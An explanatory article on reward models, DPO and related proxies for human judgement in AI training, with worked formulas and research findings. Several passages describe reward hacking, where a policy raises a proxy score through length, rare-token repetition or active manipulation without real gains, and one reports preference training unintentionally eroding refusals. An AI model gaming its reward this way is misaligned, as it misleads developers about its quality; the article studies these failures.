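# Reward models, discriminators and feature-space losses as proxies for human judgement in AI training

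## Proxies for human judgement and what makes one robust

A proxy for human judgement is a computable score or loss that developers use during training instead of asking people about each output. Training raises a score and lowers a loss. Developers of chatbots, image generators and speech synthesizers rely on proxies because they want people to find the answers helpful, the pictures convincing or the voices natural, and nobody knows how to write a formula for these qualities. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, and treat it as a probability distribution over outputs given a prompt.

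Having people judge every output is impractical, mainly because there are too many. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's account of its reasoning models, DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero for 10,400 steps on 512 sampled outputs per step, or about 5.3 million outputs. At one minute per output, one person would need about 89,000 hours to judge them all, which is more than forty years of full-time work. People could not judge the outputs in advance either, because the policy changes at every step and generates the next outputs only after learning from the last ones.

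R1-Zero could be trained with rules because a program can check the answer to a maths problem. Since no program can check whether a reply was helpful, the usual method for that is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes its steps: start from a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences between answers, fit a reward model to them, and then train the policy on the reward model's scores. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts at the reward-model stage and had people rank between four and nine answers to each. Nine ranked answers yield 36 pairs, so a modest amount of human work produces many comparisons.

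DeepSeek trained its helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers in which another language model, DeepSeek-V3, had picked the better one. The reward model therefore approximates DeepSeek-V3's judgement, which is itself a proxy for human judgement. Lambert points out that even human labels leave a gap, because the method assumes that paid labellers in a controlled setting want what later users will want.

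### Four kinds of proxy

The four common kinds of proxy are direct comparison of samples, a reward model, a distance in feature space, and a discriminator. Direct comparison has two rows in the table below because the term covers two methods. A network is frozen once its weights stop changing.

| Proxy | What it compares | What training fits | When the judge freezes | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
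| Direct comparison: reference-based loss | An output with a given target | The policy only | No learned judge; the formula never changes | Prompts with target outputs |
| Direct comparison: preference training | A preferred output with a rejected one | The policy only | No separate judge | Preference pairs |
| Reward model | Two outputs while it learns; afterwards it scores one at a time | A scoring network, then the policy | Usually before policy training | Preference pairs, then prompts |
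| Feature-space distance | A network's activations for two inputs, or average activations for two sets | The network, usually on some other task, then the policy | Usually before policy training | Reference samples |
| Discriminator | The policy's outputs with reference samples | A classifier, along with the policy | Usually not until training ends | Reference samples and fresh policy outputs |

Reward models and discriminators are both learned critics, meaning trained networks whose score serves as the training signal.

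The two methods in the top rows use no separate judge. A reference-based loss measures how far an output lies from a target, by pixel, by waveform sample or by token (a word or piece of a word). Direct preference training instead makes the preferred output of each pair more likely relative to the rejected one, without a target. Its best-known example is direct preference optimization (DPO).

A picture of vertical stripes, each one pixel wide and alternately black (0) and white (1), shows the weakness of the reference-based loss. Shifting the picture by one pixel leaves it looking the same to a viewer but flips every pixel, so the mean squared error between the two versions is 1, the largest value possible. A plain grey image at 0.5 has an error of only 0.25 against either version. If the training set contains both versions equally often, the grey image also has the lowest average error of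 any output (0.25, against 0.5 for either striped picture), so a policy that must give one picture per prompt learns to produce grey. Stripes are an extreme case, because in an ordinary photograph such a shift barely changes the smooth areas and the error is concentrated at edges and in fine texture.

Text has the same problem. Suppose the reference is "The meeting was postponed until Friday." The paraphrase "They pushed the meeting back to Friday" doesn't match it at any position, while "The meeting was postponed until Monday" matches five words out of six and is wrong. Language models usually train on a softer loss, the negative log of the probability that the policy gives each reference token, given the preceding ones. The problem remains, because probability given to a good alternative wording raises the loss exactly as much as probability given to nonsense.

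Preference pairs avoid this, since a person shown the shifted stripes and the grey card will pick the stripes. But they rely on an assumption about how choices relate to quality.

### From choices to scores, and from scores to training

The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, in which every output has a hidden score r and

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

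The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is about 0.73, so roughly 73 people in 100 would choose A. A gap of 2 gives 0.88. Because only the gap matters, scores of 102 and 101 also give 0.73, and a reward-model score is meaningful only when compared with another score for the same prompt.

To build the reward model, developers typically take a language model and add a small layer that turns its final internal state into one number. They then train it on the preference pairs by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), a loss that Lambert derives from the formula above by maximum likelihood. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose A and 1.31 if the labeller chose B, so the less expected choice, B, pushes the scores to change more.

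The policy then learns from those scores, most often by a policy-gradient method. The policy produces an output, the proxy scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make that output more likely if the score was better than expected and less likely if it was worse. The outputs are on-policy, meaning they come from the current policy and not from a fixed dataset. The algorithm needs only a single number per output, however it was produced, so the judge could be a rule, a neural network or a person.

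Judging whether an output scored better than expected requires a baseline. Some algorithms train a second large network to predict the score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced, instead samples several outputs for the same prompt (16 per question for R1-Zero), subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. Four answers that score 1, 2, 3 and 6 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87, which gives them advantages of −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training then makes the policy more likely to produce answers above the mean and less likely to produce those below it. *OR Else* (2026), a paper on policy optimization, notes that how informative this comparison is depends on the size of the group and the variety of its scores.

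The division can also amplify noise in an imperfect proxy's scores. Scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.05 produce the same four advantages as 1, 2, 3 and 6, so a difference of a few hundredths, which may be only noise in a reward model, affects the policy as much as a difference of several points. Lambert describes a proposal to drop the division for a related reason, which is that it gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong.

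To keep track of how far the policy has moved from the model it started as, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x)),

where P is the policy, Q is the starting model and the sum runs over possible outputs. It is zero when the two match. If the starting model gave two answers half the time each and the policy now gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. With the roles swapped it is 0.51, so this is not a true distance, although people in the field often call it one. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so in practice they sample from the policy and average the log-ratio.

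RLHF usually subtracts a multiple β of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model from the reward, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to that model. The penalty is heaviest where the policy puts probability on outputs that the starting model would hardly ever have produced. Such outputs are often absent from the reward model's training data too, which is much of the reason for the penalty. The divergence measures only how far the policy has moved, so of two policies with the same KL, one can be much better than the starting model and the other much worse.

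A feature-space distance also needs a feature extractor, a network whose internal activations serve as a description of the input. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (Xiao and Zhu, 2025) describes encoders that can do this for text. After training on a task such as filling in masked words, they turn a text into one or more vectors of real numbers. For images, the extractor may be a classifier trained on labelled photographs. If φ(x) stands for the activations that x produces, a simple feature-space loss is ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖². Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) is a well-known image distance built on this idea. The hope is that a shifted picture or a paraphrase lands close to the original, because telling the two apart did not help the network with its training task.

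### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

Reward hacking means raising the proxy's score without improving what the proxy stands for, or while making it worse. Lambert gives two examples from language models. In one, the model writes long, confident answers that are no more helpful than short ones. In the other, it repeats rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model's training made them score well.

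Formal definitions of reward hacking differ. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of some base policy, and hacking as what occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. Ordinary usage is wider, since it also covers a policy whose proxy score rises while its quality stays flat. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022) call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. They prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. Since nearly every proxy is hackable in this sense, it is more useful to ask how much training the hacking takes and how bad the result is, both of which differ a great deal between proxies.

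Goodhart's law is the older and broader statement. In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". The law is better known as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with this wording and Marilyn Strathern with popularizing it.

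The law covers several mechanisms, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) takes a list of four from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the proxy is the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest scores partly means choosing the luckiest errors. Picking a basketball team on height alone is the standard illustration.
- Extremal: optimization carries outputs outside the range in which proxy and goal went together.
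- Causal: the proxy tracks a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the case of answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, a reward model picks up on length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better.
- Adversarial: the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The same paper considered its own models too weak for this, and warned that its findings might break down for stronger ones.

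The damage from regressional Goodhart depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies the case M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy. Goodhart's law is very weak when the discrepancy is normally distributed. If G and ξ are independent, with mean zero and equal spread, half of any gain in M is on average a real gain in G, however high M goes. But if the discrepancy follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M. Two proxies could therefore agree with people equally often on ordinary outputs but give very different results when a policy searches for their maximum.

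### Three senses of "robust"

People who call a proxy robust may have any of three properties in mind.

One kind of robustness is robustness under optimization pressure, which means that true quality keeps rising with the score as the policy trains against the proxy. If quality falls while the score still climbs, the policy is overoptimizing the proxy. DeepSeek ran into this sort of reward hacking with R1. The second reinforcement-learning stage lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek used the preference-based reward only for the last 400 because it had found that more steps with that reward could lead to hacking.

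A proxy can also be robust on outputs unlike its training data. Testing this requires no optimization. A researcher takes outputs from a different model, subject or language, collects human verdicts on them, and counts how often the proxy agrees. A failure may be overfitting. Lambert distinguishes overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the same task, from overoptimization, where the policy does improve on the proxy but the proxy is the wrong target.

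The last is robustness under misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed form of human preference, reward or policy and the real one. Suppose three people rank three answers as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. A Bradley–Terry model gives each answer a single score, so it cannot represent this cycle. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for each of these preferences, when the true rate is 67%. Collecting more comparisons in the same proportions would not change the fit.

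A proxy can have one of these properties without the others. The rules used to score R1-Zero remained effective under optimisation, with the model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rising from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, because the rules covered correctness and layout but nothing else that readers want. The rules also can't be used to score a letter or a poem.

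By contrast, a reward model with the rare-token quirk might do very well on unfamiliar outputs, since answers from people or ordinary models almost never repeat a rare token fifty times. It might still fail within one training run, once the policy happens to produce such repetition. A reward model fitted to a few hundred pairs may assume exactly the right form of preference and still be unreliable both on unfamiliar outputs and when a policy is trained against it, though more data would help.

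## The case for comparing samples directly

The main argument for comparing samples directly is that the policy has no separate judge to exploit. Training on a fixed dataset doesn't involve searching for high-scoring outputs, so the policy doesn't come across flaws like the rare-token quirk by trial and error.

Comparing samples directly also takes less compute and is easier to run than reinforcement learning. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on generative models, notes that reinforcement learning is unstable and needs fresh samples from the policy at every update, and that developers have to train and host a reward model, and sometimes a value model too. A supervised loss on a fixed dataset avoids these problems.

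The last advantage is that researchers can work out on paper which policy would minimize the loss, so developers can find out in advance what they are asking for. Most objections to direct comparison are about whether developers want that policy.

### What cross-entropy aims at

Cross-entropy, the usual name for the token loss described earlier, is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the lowest expected loss by stating the true probabilities. Suppose that in the training data "The meeting was postponed until" continues with "Friday" 70% of the time and with "Monday" 30% of the time. A policy that gives the two words exactly those probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. Overconfidence (90% and 10%) raises it to 0.76, and an even split raises it to 0.69. In general, if p is the true distribution and q is the policy's,

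−Σ p log q = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p), the entropy of the data, does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence D(p‖q) is never negative and equals zero only when p and q match, a fact known as Gibbs' inequality. The policy that copies the data's probabilities is therefore the only optimum.

The complaint that cross-entropy treats a good paraphrase like nonsense is true for a single reference, but it is weaker for a large corpus, where the common paraphrases also appear as references.

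The bigger problem is that people don't want a model to copy its training data exactly. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), give the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A language model should know about the misconception, but nobody wants it to assert the misconception in half of its answers on the subject. Preference pairs add information about which answers people prefer, and DPO trains on them with a supervised loss.

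### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts from the RLHF objective. Write π for the policy, π_ref for a frozen copy of the starting model, and r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β D(π‖π_ref),

where the answers y come from π. Writing out the divergence and dividing by −β turns this into an equivalent problem, which is to minimize

E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) − r(x, y)/β].

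Now define a new distribution,

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this definition, the quantity to minimize becomes D(π‖π\*) − log Z(x) for each prompt. Since Z(x) does not depend on the policy, Gibbs' inequality applies again and the minimum lies at π = π\*.

The optimal policy is thus the starting model with each answer reweighted according to its reward. If the starting model gives each of two answers half the time, and their rewards are 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the higher-reward answer 73% of the time at β = 1 and more than 99.99% at β = 0.1.

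Nobody can compute Z(x) for a language model, because the sum runs over every possible answer. The trick in DPO is to solve for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the gap between two answers' rewards, and β log Z(x) is the same for both, that term cancels. Putting the policy in training in place of π\*, and using the same loss that fits a reward model, gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

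L = −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)]).

The quantity β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) is the implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward function can take this form after a shift that depends only on the prompt, provided the starting model gives every answer nonzero probability. Such a shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

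The policy is in effect its own reward model, which weakens the claim that there is nothing to exploit. DPO still assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, and its implicit reward may generalize less well than a separate reward model. Overoptimization also remains possible, a concern Rafailov and colleagues raised after performance dipped slightly late in one of their runs.

DPO still performed well. On a task where the true reward was known (writing film reviews with positive sentiment), it achieved more reward at every level of KL divergence than proximal policy optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, even when PPO trained on the true reward. On summaries of Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO's. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summary 58% of the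 time. These models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the comparison is now mostly of historical interest, but the method has lasted. Qu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *LSC-DPO*, call it a standard way to train on preferences without a reward model.

### One preference pair, two outcomes

If β is 0.1, a common setting, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected answer by 1 relative to the starting model, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1. The margin between them is 0.3, so the loss is −log σ(0.3), or about 0.55, down from 0.69 before training, when the margin was 0. The preferred answer is now about seven times as likely as it was, and the rejected answer is a little over a third as likely.

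Now suppose the two changes are −3 and −6. The implicit rewards are −0.3 and −0.6, the margin is again 0.3, and the loss is again 0.55. But the preferred answer has become twenty times less likely than before training, and the rejected one about four hundred times less likely. Other answers must have gained the lost probability, and the loss does not determine which. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026), a study of preference training for synthetic speech, also points out that the margin can grow while the likelihood of the preferred output falls.

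In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used the name "likelihood displacement" for cases where training lowers the loss but also lowers the average log-probability of the preferred answers. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

Displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked individual preferred answers through four passes over the data in DPO training. Of those that became less likely in the first pass, 99.63% kept falling in each of the next three. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that preferred answers also lost probability on prompts the policy had not trained on.

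### Why the wrong answers can gain

The simplest experiment by Razin and colleagues used one prompt and single-token answers. The model had to say whether it agreed with a statement. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Llama-3-8B, trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", also lost nearly all its probability for "Yes", but the tokens that gained were harmless variants such as lower-case "yes".

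Their explanation is geometric. A language model stores a vector for each token, and the token's score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. DPO pushes the internal state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. In a simplified one-dimensional example, suppose "No" sits at 2, "Never" at 3 and "Yes" at −2, with larger numbers meaning stronger negation. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is −1, so training moves the internal state down. A move of −1 changes the score of "No" by −2 and that of "Never" by −3, which widens the margin as intended, but it also raises the score of "Yes" by 2. When two answers are similar, the difference between them may have little to do with what makes either one good.

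The same thing happened with safety training. Razin and colleagues sampled two answers to each unsafe prompt, ranked refusals above other answers, and used a small reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs was meant only to make the models refuse, but it cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%.

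They also note that DPO often improves how well models follow ordinary instructions, so displacement may usually be harmless there. A request for advice has many good answers, and probability lost by one can shift to another. But mathematics and reasoning problems have only a few correct answers, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier findings that DPO tends to worsen performance on them.

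### Repairs

One fix is to add cross-entropy on the preferred answers to the DPO loss, so that the loss rises if those answers become less likely. In the example, the loss would then differ between the +2 and −3 cases. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used such a term and found little decline in the likelihood of preferred answers, but had no comparison run without it.

Another is to change the data. Razin and colleagues devised the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score, which measures how similar the model's representations of two answers are. It is the inner product of the two answers' summed internal states, minus the squared norm of the preferred answer's sum. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the collapse in refusals and raised the refusal rate by more than the added cross-entropy term did. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs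 worked as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again, so most of the preference data went unused.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proposes a third approach, SquaredPO, which changes the loss itself. SquaredPO strengthens the pull towards the starting model for any preferred answer that loses probability. Among preferred answers that were losing probability, the share that kept losing it fell from 99.63% to 4.21%.

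Keeping the preferred answers likely does not always make a better model. *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics* (2026) tested a repair meant to do this on Mistral-7B. With DPO, the repair raised the average score on six benchmarks from 24.26 to 36.44. With SimPO, a variant that drops the frozen starting model and uses length-adjusted log-probabilities, the average barely changed, from 36.36 to 36.37. The repair seems to have corrected a DPO run that had gone badly wrong, and to have had nothing to correct in the SimPO run.

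*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 DPO variants on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with five runs each, and found none significantly better than plain DPO. With so few runs and a strict significance threshold, the comparison could easily have missed a gain of a point or two, and it covered only one model size. Even so, the result suggests that developers should examine their preference pairs before they look for a better loss.

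### Objections to the optimum itself

In *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025), Hu, Kong and colleagues argue that DPO has a flaw even when training works exactly as its derivation intends. DPO and a broad family of related losses depend on the policy only through how far it has moved from the starting model, and they apply the same pull towards that model on every prompt. They prove that, under mild assumptions, if a policy minimizes such a loss and improves on prompts where the starting model was poor, it must get worse on prompts where the starting model was already ideal.

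For example, suppose people choose between any two of three answers in proportion to probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, so they prefer the first to the second two times out of three. Suppose the starting model already gives the answers these probabilities. At β = 1, the DPO optimum squares each probability and rescales, which gives 78%, 20% and 2%, so the policy moves away from a distribution that already matched people's preferences.

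A smaller β makes the effect more extreme. If the starting model gives the three answers equal probability, β = 0.1 raises each share to the tenth power, so a two-to-one preference becomes odds of 1,024 to 1. Hu and colleagues ran this three-answer case with a far smaller β, and DPO put nearly all the probability on the first answer.

Their alternative, EXPO, drops the implicit reward. One version adds two terms:

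log(1 + π(y_l|x) / π(y_w|x)) − λ log π(y|x),

where y in the second term is an answer sampled from the starting model. The first term is lowest on average when the policy's probabilities match people's preferences, and the second when the policy matches the starting model. In the example both are lowest at 60%, 30% and 10%, so the policy stays there. On dialogue and film-review data, EXPO also won more comparisons than DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge and a model of 2.8 billion parameters.

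How much the objection matters depends on the task. If 60% of raters prefer a correct answer and 40% prefer a popular mistake, a policy that nearly always gives the correct answer is better than one that reproduces the split. For stories or jokes, a policy that concentrates on one favourite loses variety that people value. Using RLHF instead doesn't avoid this, because it has the same optimum when the reward and β are the same.

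The claim that DPO has a known optimum also has a problem when each pair has only one label, as in many datasets, because the observed preference is then always 100%. The loss keeps falling as the margin grows, and Hu and colleagues point out that its minimizer does not depend on the starting model, whatever the value of β. In practice, limits such as early stopping keep the policy close to the starting model. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead targets a fixed gap of 1/(2β) between the two log-probability ratios, or 5 at β = 0.1, and its loss rises if the gap grows beyond that. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) presents IPO as a remedy for DPO's overfitting in this situation.

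### DPO for image generators

DPO needs the probability of each output, which is hard to compute for a diffusion model. The model makes an image by removing noise over many steps, and the image's probability depends on every path that could have led to it. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) explains how Diffusion-DPO avoids this computation. Diffusion-DPO writes the loss for a whole denoising path and uses Jensen's inequality to replace it with an upper bound that training can handle one step at a time. It then replaces each step's log-probability with the model's error in predicting the noise.

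The training algorithm adds noise to the preferred and rejected images, and both the policy and its frozen starting model predict that noise. The loss falls when the policy's error, relative to the starting model's, improves more on the preferred image than on the rejected one. It also falls when the policy gets worse on both images but more so on the rejected one, so the method has the same weakness that causes likelihood displacement. According to the survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), a variant called D3PO takes noisy images from the model's own generation process instead of adding noise to finished ones.

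### Squared error and the average

For images and sound, the oldest direct comparison is squared error against a reference. The main objection is that the guess that minimises expected squared error is an average, like the grey image that beat the stripes earlier. If a pixel is equally likely to be 0 (black) or 255 (white), guessing either value gives an expected squared error of 32,512.5. Guessing 127.5 gives the minimum, 16,256.25, even though it is never right.

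Cross-entropy does not have this problem with words, because the policy outputs a probability for each word and then picks one, so it never has to produce something halfway between "Friday" and "Monday".

In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) showed that the difficulty goes beyond averaging. They studied image restoration, where an algorithm tries to recover an original from a noisy, blurred or shrunken copy. Distortion is the average dissimilarity between restored images and their originals. Perceptual quality is how closely the restored images, as a group, follow the distribution of natural images, whether or not each one resembles its own original. It determines how well an ideal observer could tell restored images from real ones.

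In one experiment they added noise to images of handwritten digits, mixed with some blank ones. The squared-error optimum was blurry. Choosing the single most probable image avoided the blur but produced more and more blanks as the noise increased, so the results still didn't look like the original collection. Their general theorem concerns

P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D,

the best perceptual quality possible at a permitted distortion D. Here d measures the gap between the distributions of natural and restored images, and Δ is any measure of dissimilarity. They prove that P(D) never rises as D grows and that it is convex (for any d that is itself convex in its second argument). An algorithm on this curve can improve its distortion or its perceptual quality only at the expense of the other, and near either extreme a small improvement in one costs a lot of the other.

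Blau and Michaeli prove that perfect perceptual quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, and that an algorithm can stay within this limit by drawing at random from the images that could have produced the degraded copy. The pixel example reaches the limit. Choosing 0 or 255 at random gives output that looks exactly like real pixels, with an expected squared error of 32,512.5, double the minimum.

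A partial improvement is much cheaper. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives a later formula for squared error, due to Freirich and colleagues:

D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²,

where D\* is the minimum error, P is the permitted distance between the two distributions, and P\* is that distance for the averaging solution. For the pixel, P\* is 127.5. Halving it means choosing at random between 63.75 and 191.25, and the expected error is then about 20,320. Closing half the perceptual gap costs only a quarter of the extra error.

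Squared error can be defended because some uses need fidelity to the target more than a natural look. Blau and Michaeli give medical imaging as an example. When a scan is ambiguous, minimising squared error averages the possible images, and the resulting blur at least shows that the data were inconclusive. A random draw from those images would show a crisp edge that might not exist in the patient, and a doctor could not tell whether it was real.

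Low distortion may not be enough if a hospital also wants a program to sort the restored scans into healthy and diseased. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that an algorithm cannot in general minimize distortion, perceptual difference and a classifier's error rate all at once.

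## The case for a separate reward model

Both kinds of direct comparison need a target or a labelled pair for every training prompt. A reward model needs labels only for its own training, and can then score as many new outputs as the policy produces. Most arguments for a separate reward model start from this difference.

### From backflips to chatbots

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players, including on tasks where nobody could easily write down the goal. They showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They then fitted a network to the answers and trained the policy on the network's score. People judged less than 1% of the policy's behaviour and took three to five seconds per pair. A simulated robot learned to do one backflip after another from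 900 comparisons, which took people under an hour to make. On eight robotics tasks with a known reward, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the reward itself.

Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons throughout training. When they used only comparisons collected at the beginning, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to very long rallies.

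*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using about 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the summaries of its 1.3-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to general instructions to build InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. These models are long out of date, but the procedure has changed much less.

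### One step of reward-model training

Developers sample several answers to each prompt, mostly from the model they are about to train, and have people choose between them. These labels are noisy, and InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Developers then train the reward model, a language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score, to fit these choices.

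Suppose the model's final internal state consists of two numbers, the first large for long answers and the second large for answers that address the question. The new layer multiplies them by weights of 0.6 and 0.2 and adds the results. A labeller has preferred a short, relevant answer with state (1, 3) to a long, rambling one with state (3, 1). Their scores are 1.2 and 2.0, so the reward model ranks them in the wrong order. It gives the labeller's choice a probability of σ(−0.8), or 0.31, and the Bradley–Terry loss is 1.17.

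With h_w and h_l for the two states, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is

−(1 − σ(r_w − r_l)) (h_w − h_l) = −0.69 × (−2, 2).

Training moves the weights against the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on length falls to 0.46 and the weight on relevance rises to 0.34. The preferred answer now scores 1.48 and the other 1.72, so the probability of the labeller's choice rises to 0.44 and the loss falls to 0.82. A second step on the same pair would put the preferred answer ahead.

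The factor 0.69 measures how unexpected the label was. If the preferred answer had already been ahead by 3 points, the factor would have been 0.05 and the weights would hardly have moved. The other factor is the difference between the two states, so a quality that both answers share has no effect on the weights. If the answers in every pair are equally polite, the reward model learns nothing about politeness. If longer answers win most of the comparisons, the updates raise the weight on length.

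In real training, the gradient also changes the underlying language model, whose internal state has thousands of numbers with no labels for what they represent. The reward model can also overfit. When nine answers are ranked, each appears in eight pairs, and Ouyang and colleagues found that shuffling the pairs into one dataset made the reward model overfit in a single pass. Keeping all pairs from one prompt in the same update prevented this.

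Only the gaps between scores matter, so developers can shift the scores to make human-written answers average zero. They then freeze the reward model and train the policy on its scores, minus the KL penalty. For a single answer, the penalty is β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). Suppose an answer scores 1.5 and the policy is now 55 times as likely to give it as the starting model was. The log-ratio is about 4, so at β = 0.1 the penalty is about 0.4 and the reward is about 1.1. Stiennon and colleagues note that the penalty also discourages the policy from settling on a single kind of answer.

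### Reasons for keeping the judge separate

InstructGPT's reinforcement-learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels. DPO could have used them only if a person or another model had first labelled pairs of answers to them. Christiano and colleagues estimated that a separate reward model reduced the human interaction they needed by a factor of about a thousand.

A separate reward model helps only if its scores still match human judgement on outputs that nobody labelled. In the summarization work, a reward model trained on Reddit posts agreed with labellers on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, while the labellers agreed with each other on 66.9%. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the groups they had learned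 from. Both tests used text from ordinary models. A policy in training may produce text that differs much more from what the reward model learned from, and these tests don't show how far it can go before quality falls.

Developers can also test a separate reward model independently of the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) describes this as separating what the policy should achieve from how to achieve it. When a trained policy behaves badly, developers can check whether the reward was wrong or the policy failed to learn from it.

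Stiennon and colleagues ran several such tests. When they swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the model scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for human evaluators. But when the edits also made the summary shorter, it preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for humans. The tests revealed a bias towards longer summaries that the overall accuracy figure did not show.

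A reward model is also reusable. Ouyang and colleagues used theirs to choose among supervised checkpoints, to pick the best prompt for plain GPT-3, and to initialize the network that predicts rewards during PPO. Leike and colleagues say that developers can later train a more capable policy on the same reward model.

The remaining argument is that judging may be easier than doing. Most people can recognize a good backflip, but few could steer a robot's joints through one. Leike and colleagues assume this holds for many tasks, but mention yes-or-no questions as an exception, because judging such an answer can be as hard as giving it. Researchers still dispute whether the argument also means that reward models generalize better than DPO.

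### Judges that write before they score

Scalar reward models are still in use. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained its helpfulness model with a pairwise loss and a scalar output, much as OpenAI had done. It trained a separate safety model on single answers labelled safe or unsafe. This suits safety, which is closer to a pass-or-fail question.

Generative reward models produce text, and the training program reads the score or verdict from it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes the most common version, in which developers prompt a general language model to act as judge, as well as hybrids that write a critique and then output a number. In *Libra* (2025), the judge receives evaluation criteria along with the question and the answers, so developers can change the criteria without retraining the judge.

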